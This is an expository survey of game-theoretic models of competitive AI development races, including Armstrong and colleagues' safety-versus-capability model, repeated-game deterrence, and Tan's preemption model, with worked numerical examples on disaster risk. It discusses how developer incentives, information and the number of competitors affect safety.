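Now suppose each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. A stronger team chooses more safety but still gets a higher score, so the most capable team always wins.

The calculation is easiest with two teams. Suppose that each chooses a safety of *kx*, where *k* is a constant to be found. A team with capability *x* then has a score of (1 − *k*)*x* and wins with probability *x*/µ, so a cut of ε costs it ε*x*/µ. The same cut lets it overtake any rival whose capability is higher by less than ε/(1 − *k*), which raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − *k*)µ). Each unit of that chance is worth *kxe*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). For *n* teams the rule is

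*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a maximum of 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety level is 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 2/3. At an enmity of 0.5, each team sets its safety level at 2/3 of its capability, and the probability of disaster is about 0.56.

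### When teams know everyone's ability

If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends only on how far it is ahead of the second team. Let Δ be the difference between their capabilities, and suppose that the leader chooses a safety of *s*. The second team can win by choosing a safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays only if *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* must be larger than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

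*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if its lead is at least *e*. This is the most safety it can afford without tempting the second team to undercut it.

For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2. It would then have about a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. If it accepts defeat, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also an expected payoff of 0.2, so it gains nothing by undercutting the leader.

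The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| µ | Enmity *e* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

### Why knowledge raises the risk

In every row, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call the added danger when teams do have information an *information hazard*, a harm that comes from true information.

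A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, because its precautions matter only if it wins, and it probably won't. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, learning that it is strong doesn't make a team more careful. Even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of only 1/2, the same as every team chooses when no team knows its own or any other team's strength, and all weaker teams choose less.

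The strong team's caution increases so little because the weak teams have cut safety, which brings their scores closer to its own. Scores differ by as much as capabilities do when every team chooses the same safety, but by only half as much when each team's safety is half its capability. A given cut in safety then lets a team overtake twice as many rivals. For the strongest team, this extra incentive to cut safety exactly cancels the extra caution that comes from being the likely winner.

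Enmity (*e*) and µ determine whether the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or when they know everyone's. The risks are equal when µ and *e* are both 1. If enmity falls to 0.5 while µ stays at 1, a publicly known lead of 0.5 is enough for total safety, and a quarter of races between two random teams have a lead that large. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to choose total safety, which is impossible when µ is 1. Making all capabilities public therefore reduces the risk from 56% to 42%.

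The order reverses when ability matters more. With private knowledge, the winner takes risks only if its capability is low, which means every team is weak. With public knowledge, it takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however capable both are. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 10, there is about a 2% chance that both teams are weak enough for the winner to take risks and about a 10% chance that they are close enough. At the same enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge once µ exceeds about 1.67.

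Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share their knowledge when ability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage the trust an agreement would need.

The general claim that knowledge is dangerous depends heavily on comparing it with complete ignorance. A developer that has already built several generations of a technology knows a good deal about its own ability, so the practical choice is between private and public knowledge. In the model, neither of these is safer in general.

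### When luck can overturn a lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model for two states but add luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

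The number *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 2 and about 88% of the time when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. The simplest case is two states that know they are exactly equal. A cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4. Each state balances this gain against the extra risk and chooses a safety of 2/(*em*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, that is about 0.11 when *m* is 20, about 0.44 when *m* is 5, and total safety when *m* is 2.2 or less.

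Luck also changes the effect of information. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. Public knowledge is dangerous because states that discover they are nearly level cut corners, but they quickly lose their reason to do so as *m* falls. With private knowledge, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and their behaviour changes more slowly. As in the earlier result, a race in which no state knows even its own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own.

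This suggests that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and becomes more dangerous near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this change in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and the American and British governments thought extra effort would bring a bomb sooner. The model takes *m* as fixed and known to both sides, so it does not describe a race that becomes more decisive over time.

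Emery-Xu and colleagues also match four historical cases to combinations of information and distance between rivals. The best fit is the space race, in which the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind and led it to speed up a delayed satellite programme. The missile race fits less well. They argue that the United States built missiles quickly because it wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union. But when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000, so most of the build-up came after it had learned of its mistake. The cases illustrate the model, but they are a weak test of it because there is only one for each combination.

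### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

If capabilities are public and the highest score always wins, a larger lead always makes the race safer, because a team that is far behind cannot win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states that learn about a technology over time and must decide when to deploy it, and find that a large gap can also make a race more dangerous.

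The model has three levels of knowledge, and each state has some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology carries no risk. As before, a disaster harms both states, and enmity measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

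If two states are level, both one step below the top, and both wait, one will eventually win safely, and each has an even chance. If one instead deploys the weaker version, the race ends in the current period with probability *q*, which includes a small probability *d* of disaster. When deployment ends the race, that state's chance of winning is nearly certain instead of even. This gives it an expected gain of *eq*/2, where *e* is enmity, against an expected loss of *d* from disaster. Both states therefore wait only if *eq* is no more than 2*d*. If *q* is 20% and *d* is 1%, enmity must be 0.1 or less.

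Suppose one state is a step behind. The weaker version is the most advanced this laggard can build, so deploying it is much riskier for the laggard than for the leader. If enmity is moderate, or that version is unlikely to work, the laggard waits. The danger then rises if the laggard catches up, because both states start to deploy. If enmity is high and the laggard's version has a reasonable chance of success, the laggard deploys it despite the risk. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can deploy an equally powerful version more safely.

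Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for a limited range of risks and rates of progress, and extend it numerically to a wider range. The pattern depends on the assumption, which they call crucial, that a state's chance of ending the race in a given period is unaffected by how far ahead its rival is. If a leader can get too far ahead to catch, a desperate laggard has much less reason to gamble.

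Safety research can also backfire in their model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of a disaster from each attempt is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, a state that is behind waits. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy only the safer version. Research that reduced the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy technology they had been avoiding, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Reducing the risk further, to nearly nothing, would make the race safer again.

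This *risk compensation* matters less when enmity is high, because the states are then more likely to be using the dangerous version already, in which case making it safer is a clear gain. The figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so states that failed to coordinate on it could face larger risks. Lower enmity never makes that equilibrium more dangerous.

### Whose precautions count, and how many competitors

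Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. In a real race, the loser may also run dangerous tests before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making the overall level of safety a weighted average of the two states' choices. The more weight the loser has, the less safety both states choose. With no knowledge of capabilities, no luck, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, giving the two states equal weight lowers the safety each chooses from 1/2 to 1/4 and raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 75%. At this level of enmity, a state gains nothing from making its rival's victory safer, so it takes fewer precautions.

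Differences in whose precautions count also help to explain why models disagree about the effect of extra competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cuts safety loses ε/*n*, because its own carelessness matters only if it wins. As more teams join, this loss shrinks while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. With µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% if teams know no capabilities, from 56% to 72% if each team knows only its own, and from 42% to 67% if each knows everyone's.

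More teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At µ = 5, again with an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. A team of a given capability takes more risk against four rivals than against one, but the best of five teams is very unlikely to be weak. If all capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from about 10% to 22%, because a close second is more likely with more teams.

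In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two is usually the worst number of competitors. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but the player with the loosest restrictions sets the probability of a catastrophe for everyone. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without reducing the danger. As a result, all players choose the same level of restriction in any equilibrium where they do not randomise, and the player most eager to win determines which levels are possible.

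In Polborn's model a catastrophe is worth −1, losing is worth 0 and winning is worth π. A player with looseness *x* wins with a probability proportional to *x* raised to the power α, so α plays the same role as decisiveness. Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. If π is 0.1 for the most eager player, catastrophe is ten times as far below defeat as victory is above it. The lowest equilibrium probability of catastrophe is then:

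| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A player whose technology is 10% looser than its only rival's wins about 57% of the time when α = 3 and about 95% when α = 30. If a small advantage decides the contest, players who fear catastrophe far more than defeat can therefore still accept a 42% chance of catastrophe. These are also the best equilibrium outcomes, since there is always an equilibrium in which every player is as reckless as possible.

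In Polborn's model, the risk falls with more players because a player that slightly loosens its restrictions is less likely to beat all its rivals, but still bears the full extra risk of its own destruction whether or not it would have won. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness harms it only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the field grows. An extra competitor may therefore be less of a problem if any developer's system could cause the disaster than if only the first powerful system could. Competition still adds risk in Polborn's model, since a lone developer would choose a safer level than any number of competitors would.

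Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If a fixed amount of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

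They also find that each firm expects to benefit from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each expects to lose, yet all of them keep racing. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm leaving the race would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that AGI brings a 10% chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 1, and otherwise gives the winner a prize of 1. With *n* equal firms, each has an expected payoff of 0.9/*n* − 0.1. This is 0.08 with five firms, zero with nine and −0.025 with twelve. If one of the twelve leaves and the others continue as before, it loses its chance at the prize but still faces the 10% risk, so its payoff falls to −0.1. No firm gains by leaving, even though all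 twelve would prefer that nobody built AGI. If extra firms also made the race more dangerous, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, the payoff would turn negative with fewer than nine firms.

Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot produce this result, because some team always builds the system. The later model also offers an explanation for why company leaders invest billions in AI while calling for regulation. The two are consistent if the leaders would lose by stopping alone but gain if everyone had to slow down. Their behaviour does not show that this explanation is true, since a leader who expected to profit from AGI might also want rules, for instance to burden smaller rivals.

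In this model, more computing power and other resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, since each can then put more into safety as well as speed. A policy that limits resources could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

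### What a single choice leaves out

When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team knows how able its rivals are but does not see how much safety they choose until the race is over. Two teams that know nothing about their abilities, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, would each double their expected payoff if both chose total safety, but neither can offer its own caution in exchange for the other's or respond if the other cuts corners.

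Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach the equilibrium through a ratchet, in which each team repeatedly reduces its safety a little in response to the others. Their model includes only the end point of that process. If teams could observe and respond to each other in this way, a team might also hold its safety steady to show it was willing to cooperate, or threaten to cut safety if a rival did.

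Stafford and colleagues' model has many periods, but they consider only Markov perfect equilibria, in which neither state can reward past restraint or punish past recklessness.

Knowing about rivals' capabilities may make developers safer when they can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a result from Fudenberg and Koh, who model firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety does, because a firm that cannot see its rival pull ahead cannot make its own restraint depend on the rival's. The finding that ignorance is safest therefore applies to developers who choose once and cannot react, and is a poor guide to whether developers who meet repeatedly should be open with each other.

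## Repeated play and the threat of retaliation

Developers in a real race make many decisions, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. A developer that gains by racing this year may lose more if its rival responds by racing every year afterwards. Mutual restraint can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game even when racing is the dominant strategy in each round taken alone.

### The grim trigger

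Suppose two developers, A and B, play the same prisoner's dilemma every year. Each year a developer gets a payoff, such as profit, of *T* if it races alone, *R* if both show restraint and *P* if both race, where *T* > *R* > *P*. A restrained developer whose rival races gets less than *P*. For now, nothing either developer does can end the race.

The *grim trigger* is the strategy of showing restraint until someone races, then racing for good. If both use it, each gets *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. If A races instead, it gets *T* this year and *P* in every later year. A therefore keeps to restraint if

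*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 for restraint to be an equilibrium. If A races, it gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every year that follows. At a discount factor of 0.9, A's total discounted payoff is 30 from restraint and 14 from racing. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 5, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.75.

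The threat is credible, as subgame perfection requires, because once A has raced, each developer expects the other to keep racing, and racing is the best reply. No harsher threat is available, because a developer can always secure at least *P* by racing. So if the discount factor is below the threshold, no strategy can sustain unbroken restraint.

Repetition also reduces how much a developer must trust its rival for restraint to make sense. Suppose each developer chooses between the grim trigger and constant racing, and a restrained developer gets 0 in a year when its rival races. With a discount factor of 0.9, a developer that uses the grim trigger against a constant racer ends up only 1 worse off than if it had always raced, because it is restrained for only the first year. Against a rival that also uses the grim trigger, it ends up 16 better off. A developer should therefore start with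 restraint if it is more than about 6% confident that its rival will also use the grim trigger.

### The folk theorem

The grim trigger is one case of a more general result. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that a combination of average payoffs in a two-player game can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough, provided that the game can produce that combination and each player gets more than its opponent could hold it down to. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition, which makes it possible to reward players for carrying out a punishment.

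In the example, an opponent can hold a developer down to 1 a year, so any feasible pair of averages above 1 can be sustained in equilibrium. This includes mutual restraint, but also very unequal arrangements. For example, A could race every third year while B always shows restraint. A would then average about 3.7 a year and B would average 2, which B might accept because it would otherwise get 1. Constant racing also remains an equilibrium however patient the developers are. Because the theorem allows all these outcomes, it gives only limited support to arguments for cooperation that use it, such as Robin Young's proof about shared investment in safety.

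The theorem assumes that there is no known last round, that players can observe each other's past actions and that they are patient. An AI race may violate any of these assumptions.

### Can developers see the end coming?

If both developers know which round is last, nobody can retaliate after it, so both race in it. Racing in the second-to-last round cannot make the last round any worse, so both race in the second-to-last round too. The same reasoning applies back to the first round. As Fudenberg and Maskin note, constant racing is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed, known number of rounds.

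They also show that this unravelling depends on the players being certain of each other's motives. In a long but finite game, a small chance that a rival will retaliate even against its own interest can support the same outcomes as an endless game. The outcome depends on the kind of irrational behaviour the players think possible.

An uncertain end weakens the threat of retaliation much less than a known one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) treats a 20% chance that the game ends after a round as a discount factor of 0.8. If developers are also impatient, with a discount factor of 0.9, the two factors multiply to give an effective factor of 0.72.

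No developer knows when, or whether, an AI race will end, so the strict version of the unravelling argument doesn't apply. But developers may come to think the end is near. If they see a 50% chance that the next system will settle the race, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes an effective 0.45, below the example's threshold of 0.5. Restraint could then hold for years and fail when the systems are most dangerous. Developers who foresee that failure also have less to lose by racing earlier.

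### Slow and mistaken detection

A developer cannot punish what it doesn't see. Suppose that B takes *k* years to discover that A is racing. A then gets *T* for *k* years instead of one, and the condition for restraint becomes

δ*ᵏ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, restraint survives a delay of six years but not seven. With a discount factor of 0.7, it fails at a delay of two years. Restraint depends on how much weight a developer gives to the moment when its rival responds, so faster detection has the same effect as greater patience.

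Another problem is that players may retaliate by mistake. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced too much or that demand is weak. Cheating would be profitable if members never responded to low prices, so they have to respond, and they sometimes start a price war when nobody has cheated.

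To quantify this dilemma for the two developers, suppose that each year B detects racing with probability *q*, and that when both show restraint a false alarm starts permanent racing with probability *f*. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is an equilibrium only if *q* is at least 0.11 + 2*f*. Without false alarms, an 11% chance of detection is enough to deter racing. If the yearly chance of a false alarm is 10%, the chance of detection must be at least 31%, and the value of the arrangement to each developer falls from 30 to about 20.5. Restraint can therefore survive monitoring that misses some violations, but false alarms do much more harm.

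### Patience and the risk of disaster

Experiments support the claim that the prospect of future play encourages cooperation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó 2005), participants played prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. A higher chance of continuing significantly reduced opportunism, by about as much as the theory predicts.

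If a disaster could end the game even when both developers show restraint, future payoffs count for less, just as they would if the developers were less patient. If the yearly probability of disaster is *h*, next year's payoff arrives only with probability 1 − *h*, so the effective discount factor is δ(1 − *h*). In the example, developers with a discount factor of 0.6 could sustain restraint without this risk. A 20% yearly risk lowers their effective discount factor to 0.48, which is too low for the threat of retaliation to sustain restraint.

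Risk that comes only from racing has the opposite effect, because it makes both the deviation and the punishment worse for the deviator. If there is a 20% chance of disaster in any year when at least one developer races, and none otherwise, the required discount factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.46. The drop is small because the disaster destroys only later payoffs, which a developer near the threshold doesn't value very highly.

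### Winning before the rival can retaliate

The most serious problem with relying on retaliation is that a developer that suddenly speeds up may win the race before anyone can respond. The grim trigger assumes that a developer that races alone this year will face the same rival next year, with the same power to punish it.

A small extension, constructed here for illustration, removes that assumption. Suppose that a developer which races alone wins outright with probability *w* and receives a prize worth *W* the following year. If it doesn't win, both race from then on. Restraint requires

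*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ[*wW* + (1 − *w*)*P*/(1 − δ)].

With *R* = 3, *T* = 5, *P* = 1, *W* = 50 and δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 30 and the right-hand side is 14 + 36*w*, so restraint is an equilibrium only if *w* is at most about 0.44. If the prize *W* is 100, the limit falls to about 0.20.

Well before *w* reaches the limit, a developer needs high confidence in its rival's restraint to justify using the grim trigger. Suppose that *w* is 0.4 and that a developer gets nothing once its rival has won. If the rival uses the grim trigger, the developer's payoff from using it too is only 1.6 higher than from constant racing. If the rival always races, the payoff from using the grim trigger is 4.6 lower. The developer would need to be about 74% confident of its rival's restraint, compared with 6% when no burst of speed could win.

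Greater patience may not help either. At a discount factor of 0.9, a prize of 50 is worth the same as 5 a year forever. If winning always brings 5 a year forever, a more patient developer places a higher value on both the prize and continued restraint. The condition becomes δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − *w*), and no discount factor below 1 satisfies it when *w* is 0.5 or more. The folk theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the players face the same game in every round.

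Patience can even cause conflict. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) studies adversaries, such as states or litigants, who can settle for now but cannot sign a lasting agreement to disarm. Open conflict is costly, but the winner gains a long-lasting advantage and may no longer have to pay for arms or lawyers, so a player who cares more about the future is more willing to fight. The threat of retaliation also disappears if the loser is eliminated. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) had already reported a similar effect in a model of conflict over resources.

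The two developers can be in the same position if racing alone lowers a developer's payoff at first. Suppose *T* is 2 instead of 5, *w* is 0.8, and the winner gets 5 a year forever. An impatient developer with a discount factor of 0.4 holds back, because restraint is worth 5 and racing is worth 4.8. If the discount factor is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and racing is worth 39.8, so a patient developer races.

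McBride and Skaperdas also tested their prediction in a laboratory, where participants chose between a guaranteed payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict. Participants chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. This is consistent with Dal Bó's result, because his participants could still retaliate after someone defected. So whether a longer future favours restraint in an AI race depends on whether a developer that falls behind can still retaliate.

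### RAND's repeated game

Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model of two countries to a race with many rounds. In each round, both countries choose their pace, and AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. If it arrives, the game ends with the one-shot payoffs (*A* for coming first, *B* for coming second, less *c* if either accelerated). If it doesn't, both receive an interim return from ordinary progress and play again. Each gets *C* if both kept to the baseline and *D* if both accelerated, while a country that accelerated alone gets *F*. The model has no separate discount factor.

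If both countries use the grim trigger, their condition for cooperation can be written as

*c* + *p*(*C* − *D*)/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*),

where *x* is still the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one. Cooperation is easier if the first-mover advantage is small, if acceleration does little to improve a country's chance of being first, and if accelerating alone brings little extra income. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the condition depends almost entirely on whether *C* is greater than *D*.

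The threat of retaliation can greatly lower the threshold for *c* in this model. In the earlier example with *A* = 1, *B* = 0.5 and *x* = 0, the one-shot threshold was 0.25. Suppose that the interim returns are all equal and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. The threshold would still be 0.25 if the countries had to commit to one pace until AGI arrived, but with the grim trigger it falls to 0.025. A country that accelerates gains an advantage for only one round, in which AGI will probably not arrive, but the resulting race exposes it to the cost *c* whenever AGI does arrive.

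However, this result relies on the assumption that the chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round, no matter how fast the countries go. Acceleration changes which country is likely to reach AGI first, but not when AGI is likely to arrive. If accelerating raised the chance of arrival in that round to 50%, the threshold for *c* would rise to 0.125. If it made arrival certain, the threshold would return to 0.25, and the threat of retaliation would add nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of arrival might change as knowledge accumulates, but leave this to future work.

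They also don't estimate the interim returns, which can determine the answer. *C* may not exceed *D*, since faster progress might well earn more along the way. In the example with a 10% chance of arrival, suppose that *c* is 0.1 and that accelerating, alone or together, earns 0.01 more per round than mutual restraint. That is a fiftieth of the difference between coming first and second, but it is enough to make cooperation fail.

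Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment can work only if each country can detect the other's acceleration, so they recommend verification. By contrast, repeated play makes the competition worse in Root's RAND model, where the United States and China sabotage each other.

### Why both sides might prefer to forgive

Even when a developer can detect racing and has time to respond, it may not want to carry out the grim trigger. Suppose A has raced for a year and B is about to start racing forever. Both would get 1 a year, but if B forgave A, both could return to 3 a year. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk to each other would probably agree to forgive. But if A expects forgiveness, it gains 2 by racing and loses nothing later, so the threat does not deter A.

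Subgame perfection does not rule out such threats, because it only requires that neither player would gain by backing out alone. Farrell and Maskin therefore look for equilibria in which the players never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of the same plan. In a prisoner's dilemma, punishing only the offender can achieve this. After A races, it must show restraint for a year while B races, and then both return to restraint. B has no reason to forgive early, since it gets 5 that year instead of 3.

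With a discount factor of 0.9 and a payoff of 0 for the restrained developer, one year of this penance is enough. A gains 2 by racing but loses 3 a year later, which is equivalent to losing 2.7 now. If A refuses the penance and races again, it gains 1 but still has to do the penance the following year, so it does better to accept. More generally, van Damme (1986) shows in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that patient players can use punishments that profit the punisher to sustain any outcome the folk theorem allows in this game. Fewer outcomes can be sustained in other games. For example, Farrell and Maskin find that two firms competing on price can sustain full collusion only if each gets almost a third of the profits.

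In an AI race, penance requires the offender to stand still while its rival moves ahead. If a year of racing alone can win outright, penance gives the victim a chance to eliminate the offender. Penance is also a milder threat than permanent racing. In the example with a prize of 50 and nothing for the loser, one year of penance sustains restraint only if *w* is at most about 0.26, compared with 0.44 for the grim trigger. A longer penance would raise this limit, but if it were too long, the offender would do better to keep racing.

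Punishing can also be dangerous for the punisher if the disaster is shared. B gains 2 by racing alone for a year but risks a future worth 27, so it would rather forgive A if it thinks that year carries more than about a 7% chance of disaster. B's reluctance to punish does no harm if A agrees about the risk, because A would not have raced in the first place. But if A puts the risk at 2% and B puts it at 10%, A gains by racing and B prefers not to retaliate, so the developer that worries less about disaster can break the agreement with little penalty.

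## When stopping is final

Developers can retaliate or forgive only if they can change course. But some moves in an AI race may be permanent, and two recent models give each developer one irreversible move. In Tan's model, that move is deploying a system, which creates the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, it is stopping, which helps to end the danger. Partly because of this difference, the models lead to different conclusions about whether the risk of a shared disaster can restrain a race.

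### Deploying before a rival does

Tan treats AGI as an option in the financial sense. Each of two developers has the right to deploy whenever it chooses, at a cost of *I*. The theory of such investments usually favours waiting when the outcome is very uncertain, because a firm that waits can avoid an expensive mistake. But each developer also has a reason to *preempt*, or move early so that its rival cannot move first.

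Suppose that the system is safe with probability *q* and that a safe system is worth *V*. The first developer to deploy, the leader, keeps most of that value, and the follower gets a share *S*. If the system is unsafe, each developer loses *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The expected disaster loss, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds the *preemption threshold*,

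*I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*),

however large *D* is. The disaster does matter if the developer asks whether leading is worthwhile at all. The leader's own payoff is positive only if *V* exceeds a break-even threshold,

(*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*q*).

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*. In this range, a developer would rather lead than follow, even though it expects to lose by leading.

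With *S* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10, the preemption threshold is about 3.3 and the break-even threshold is 15. Doubling *D* to 20 leaves the preemption threshold unchanged and raises the break-even threshold to 27.5. With *D* still at 10, a planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until *V* reached 22. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko 2026), which adds a fee to Tan's model, shows that *D* need only exceed *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *q*)), about 0.67 here, for the suicide region to exist.

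### Could both developers wait?

Suppose *V* is 10, well inside the suicide region. A developer that deploys alone gets −2 and its follower gets −4. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first and expects −3. If both wait, each gets 0.

This is an assurance game, as is every case in the suicide region. A larger *D* widens that region, and so widens the range of values at which neither developer wants to deploy alone. *D* cancels in a comparison of leading with following, but that comparison leaves out joint waiting, so the cancellation does not by itself rule joint waiting out.

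Tan compares the AI race with nuclear deterrence, where a side that holds back survives. A first strike is therefore justified only if the prize is at least (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*, which rises with *D*. An AI developer has the same break-even threshold when the follower gets nothing, but a developer that waits expects its rival to accelerate, which is the default in Tan's model. Tan attributes this difference to the fact that a developer that has lost the race to AGI cannot strike back as a nuclear power can.

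A better argument for his conclusion, which he does not make, assumes that the developers look ahead. Suppose both expect *V* to rise past 15, the value above which a lone deployer gains, so they will not wait forever. If A expects B to deploy when *V* is 16, A does better to deploy just before that and get about 0.4 than to follow and get −3.4. B would then want to deploy just before A, and so on down to a *V* of 3.3, where leading and following both yield about −4.7. Each developer would be far better off if both waited, but each does worse if it waits slightly longer than the other.

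Safety research can break this chain. In Tan's model, *q* rises with the time spent on research. If *q* rose to 0.9 while *V* stayed at 10, even the follower would get 0.8, more than the −2 a leader gets by deploying now. *D* does not cancel in this comparison because the later deployment is safer.

At 0.9, however, each developer would still want to move slightly before the other, and safety hardly improves in so short a time. Waiting therefore requires each to trust the other for long enough to make a difference. With these numbers, it is enough for both to hold back until *q* reaches about 0.57, even if both then rush. In Tan's model, this takes about a fifth as long as the research that brought *q* to 0.5.

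Tan derives his thresholds from payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future research. He shows that the size of a shared disaster will not deter a developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but he does not show that the rival will deploy.

### When each developer thinks it is the safer one

The size of the disaster affects the choice between leading and following if a developer thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*. It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of being safe.

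Suppose the follower gets nothing, *D* is 10 and *I* is 1. If both systems have a 50% chance of being safe, the preemption threshold is 2. If a developer gives its own system a 50% chance and its rival's 40%, the premium is 1, which covers the deployment cost, so the threshold falls to zero. A larger *D* makes this developer more eager to go first. Each developer can believe that its own system is safer, although at most one can be right. Tan sees this reasoning in the public justifications that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have given for competing at the frontier. A developer that gave its own system a 50% chance and its rival's 60% would hold back until *V* reached 4.

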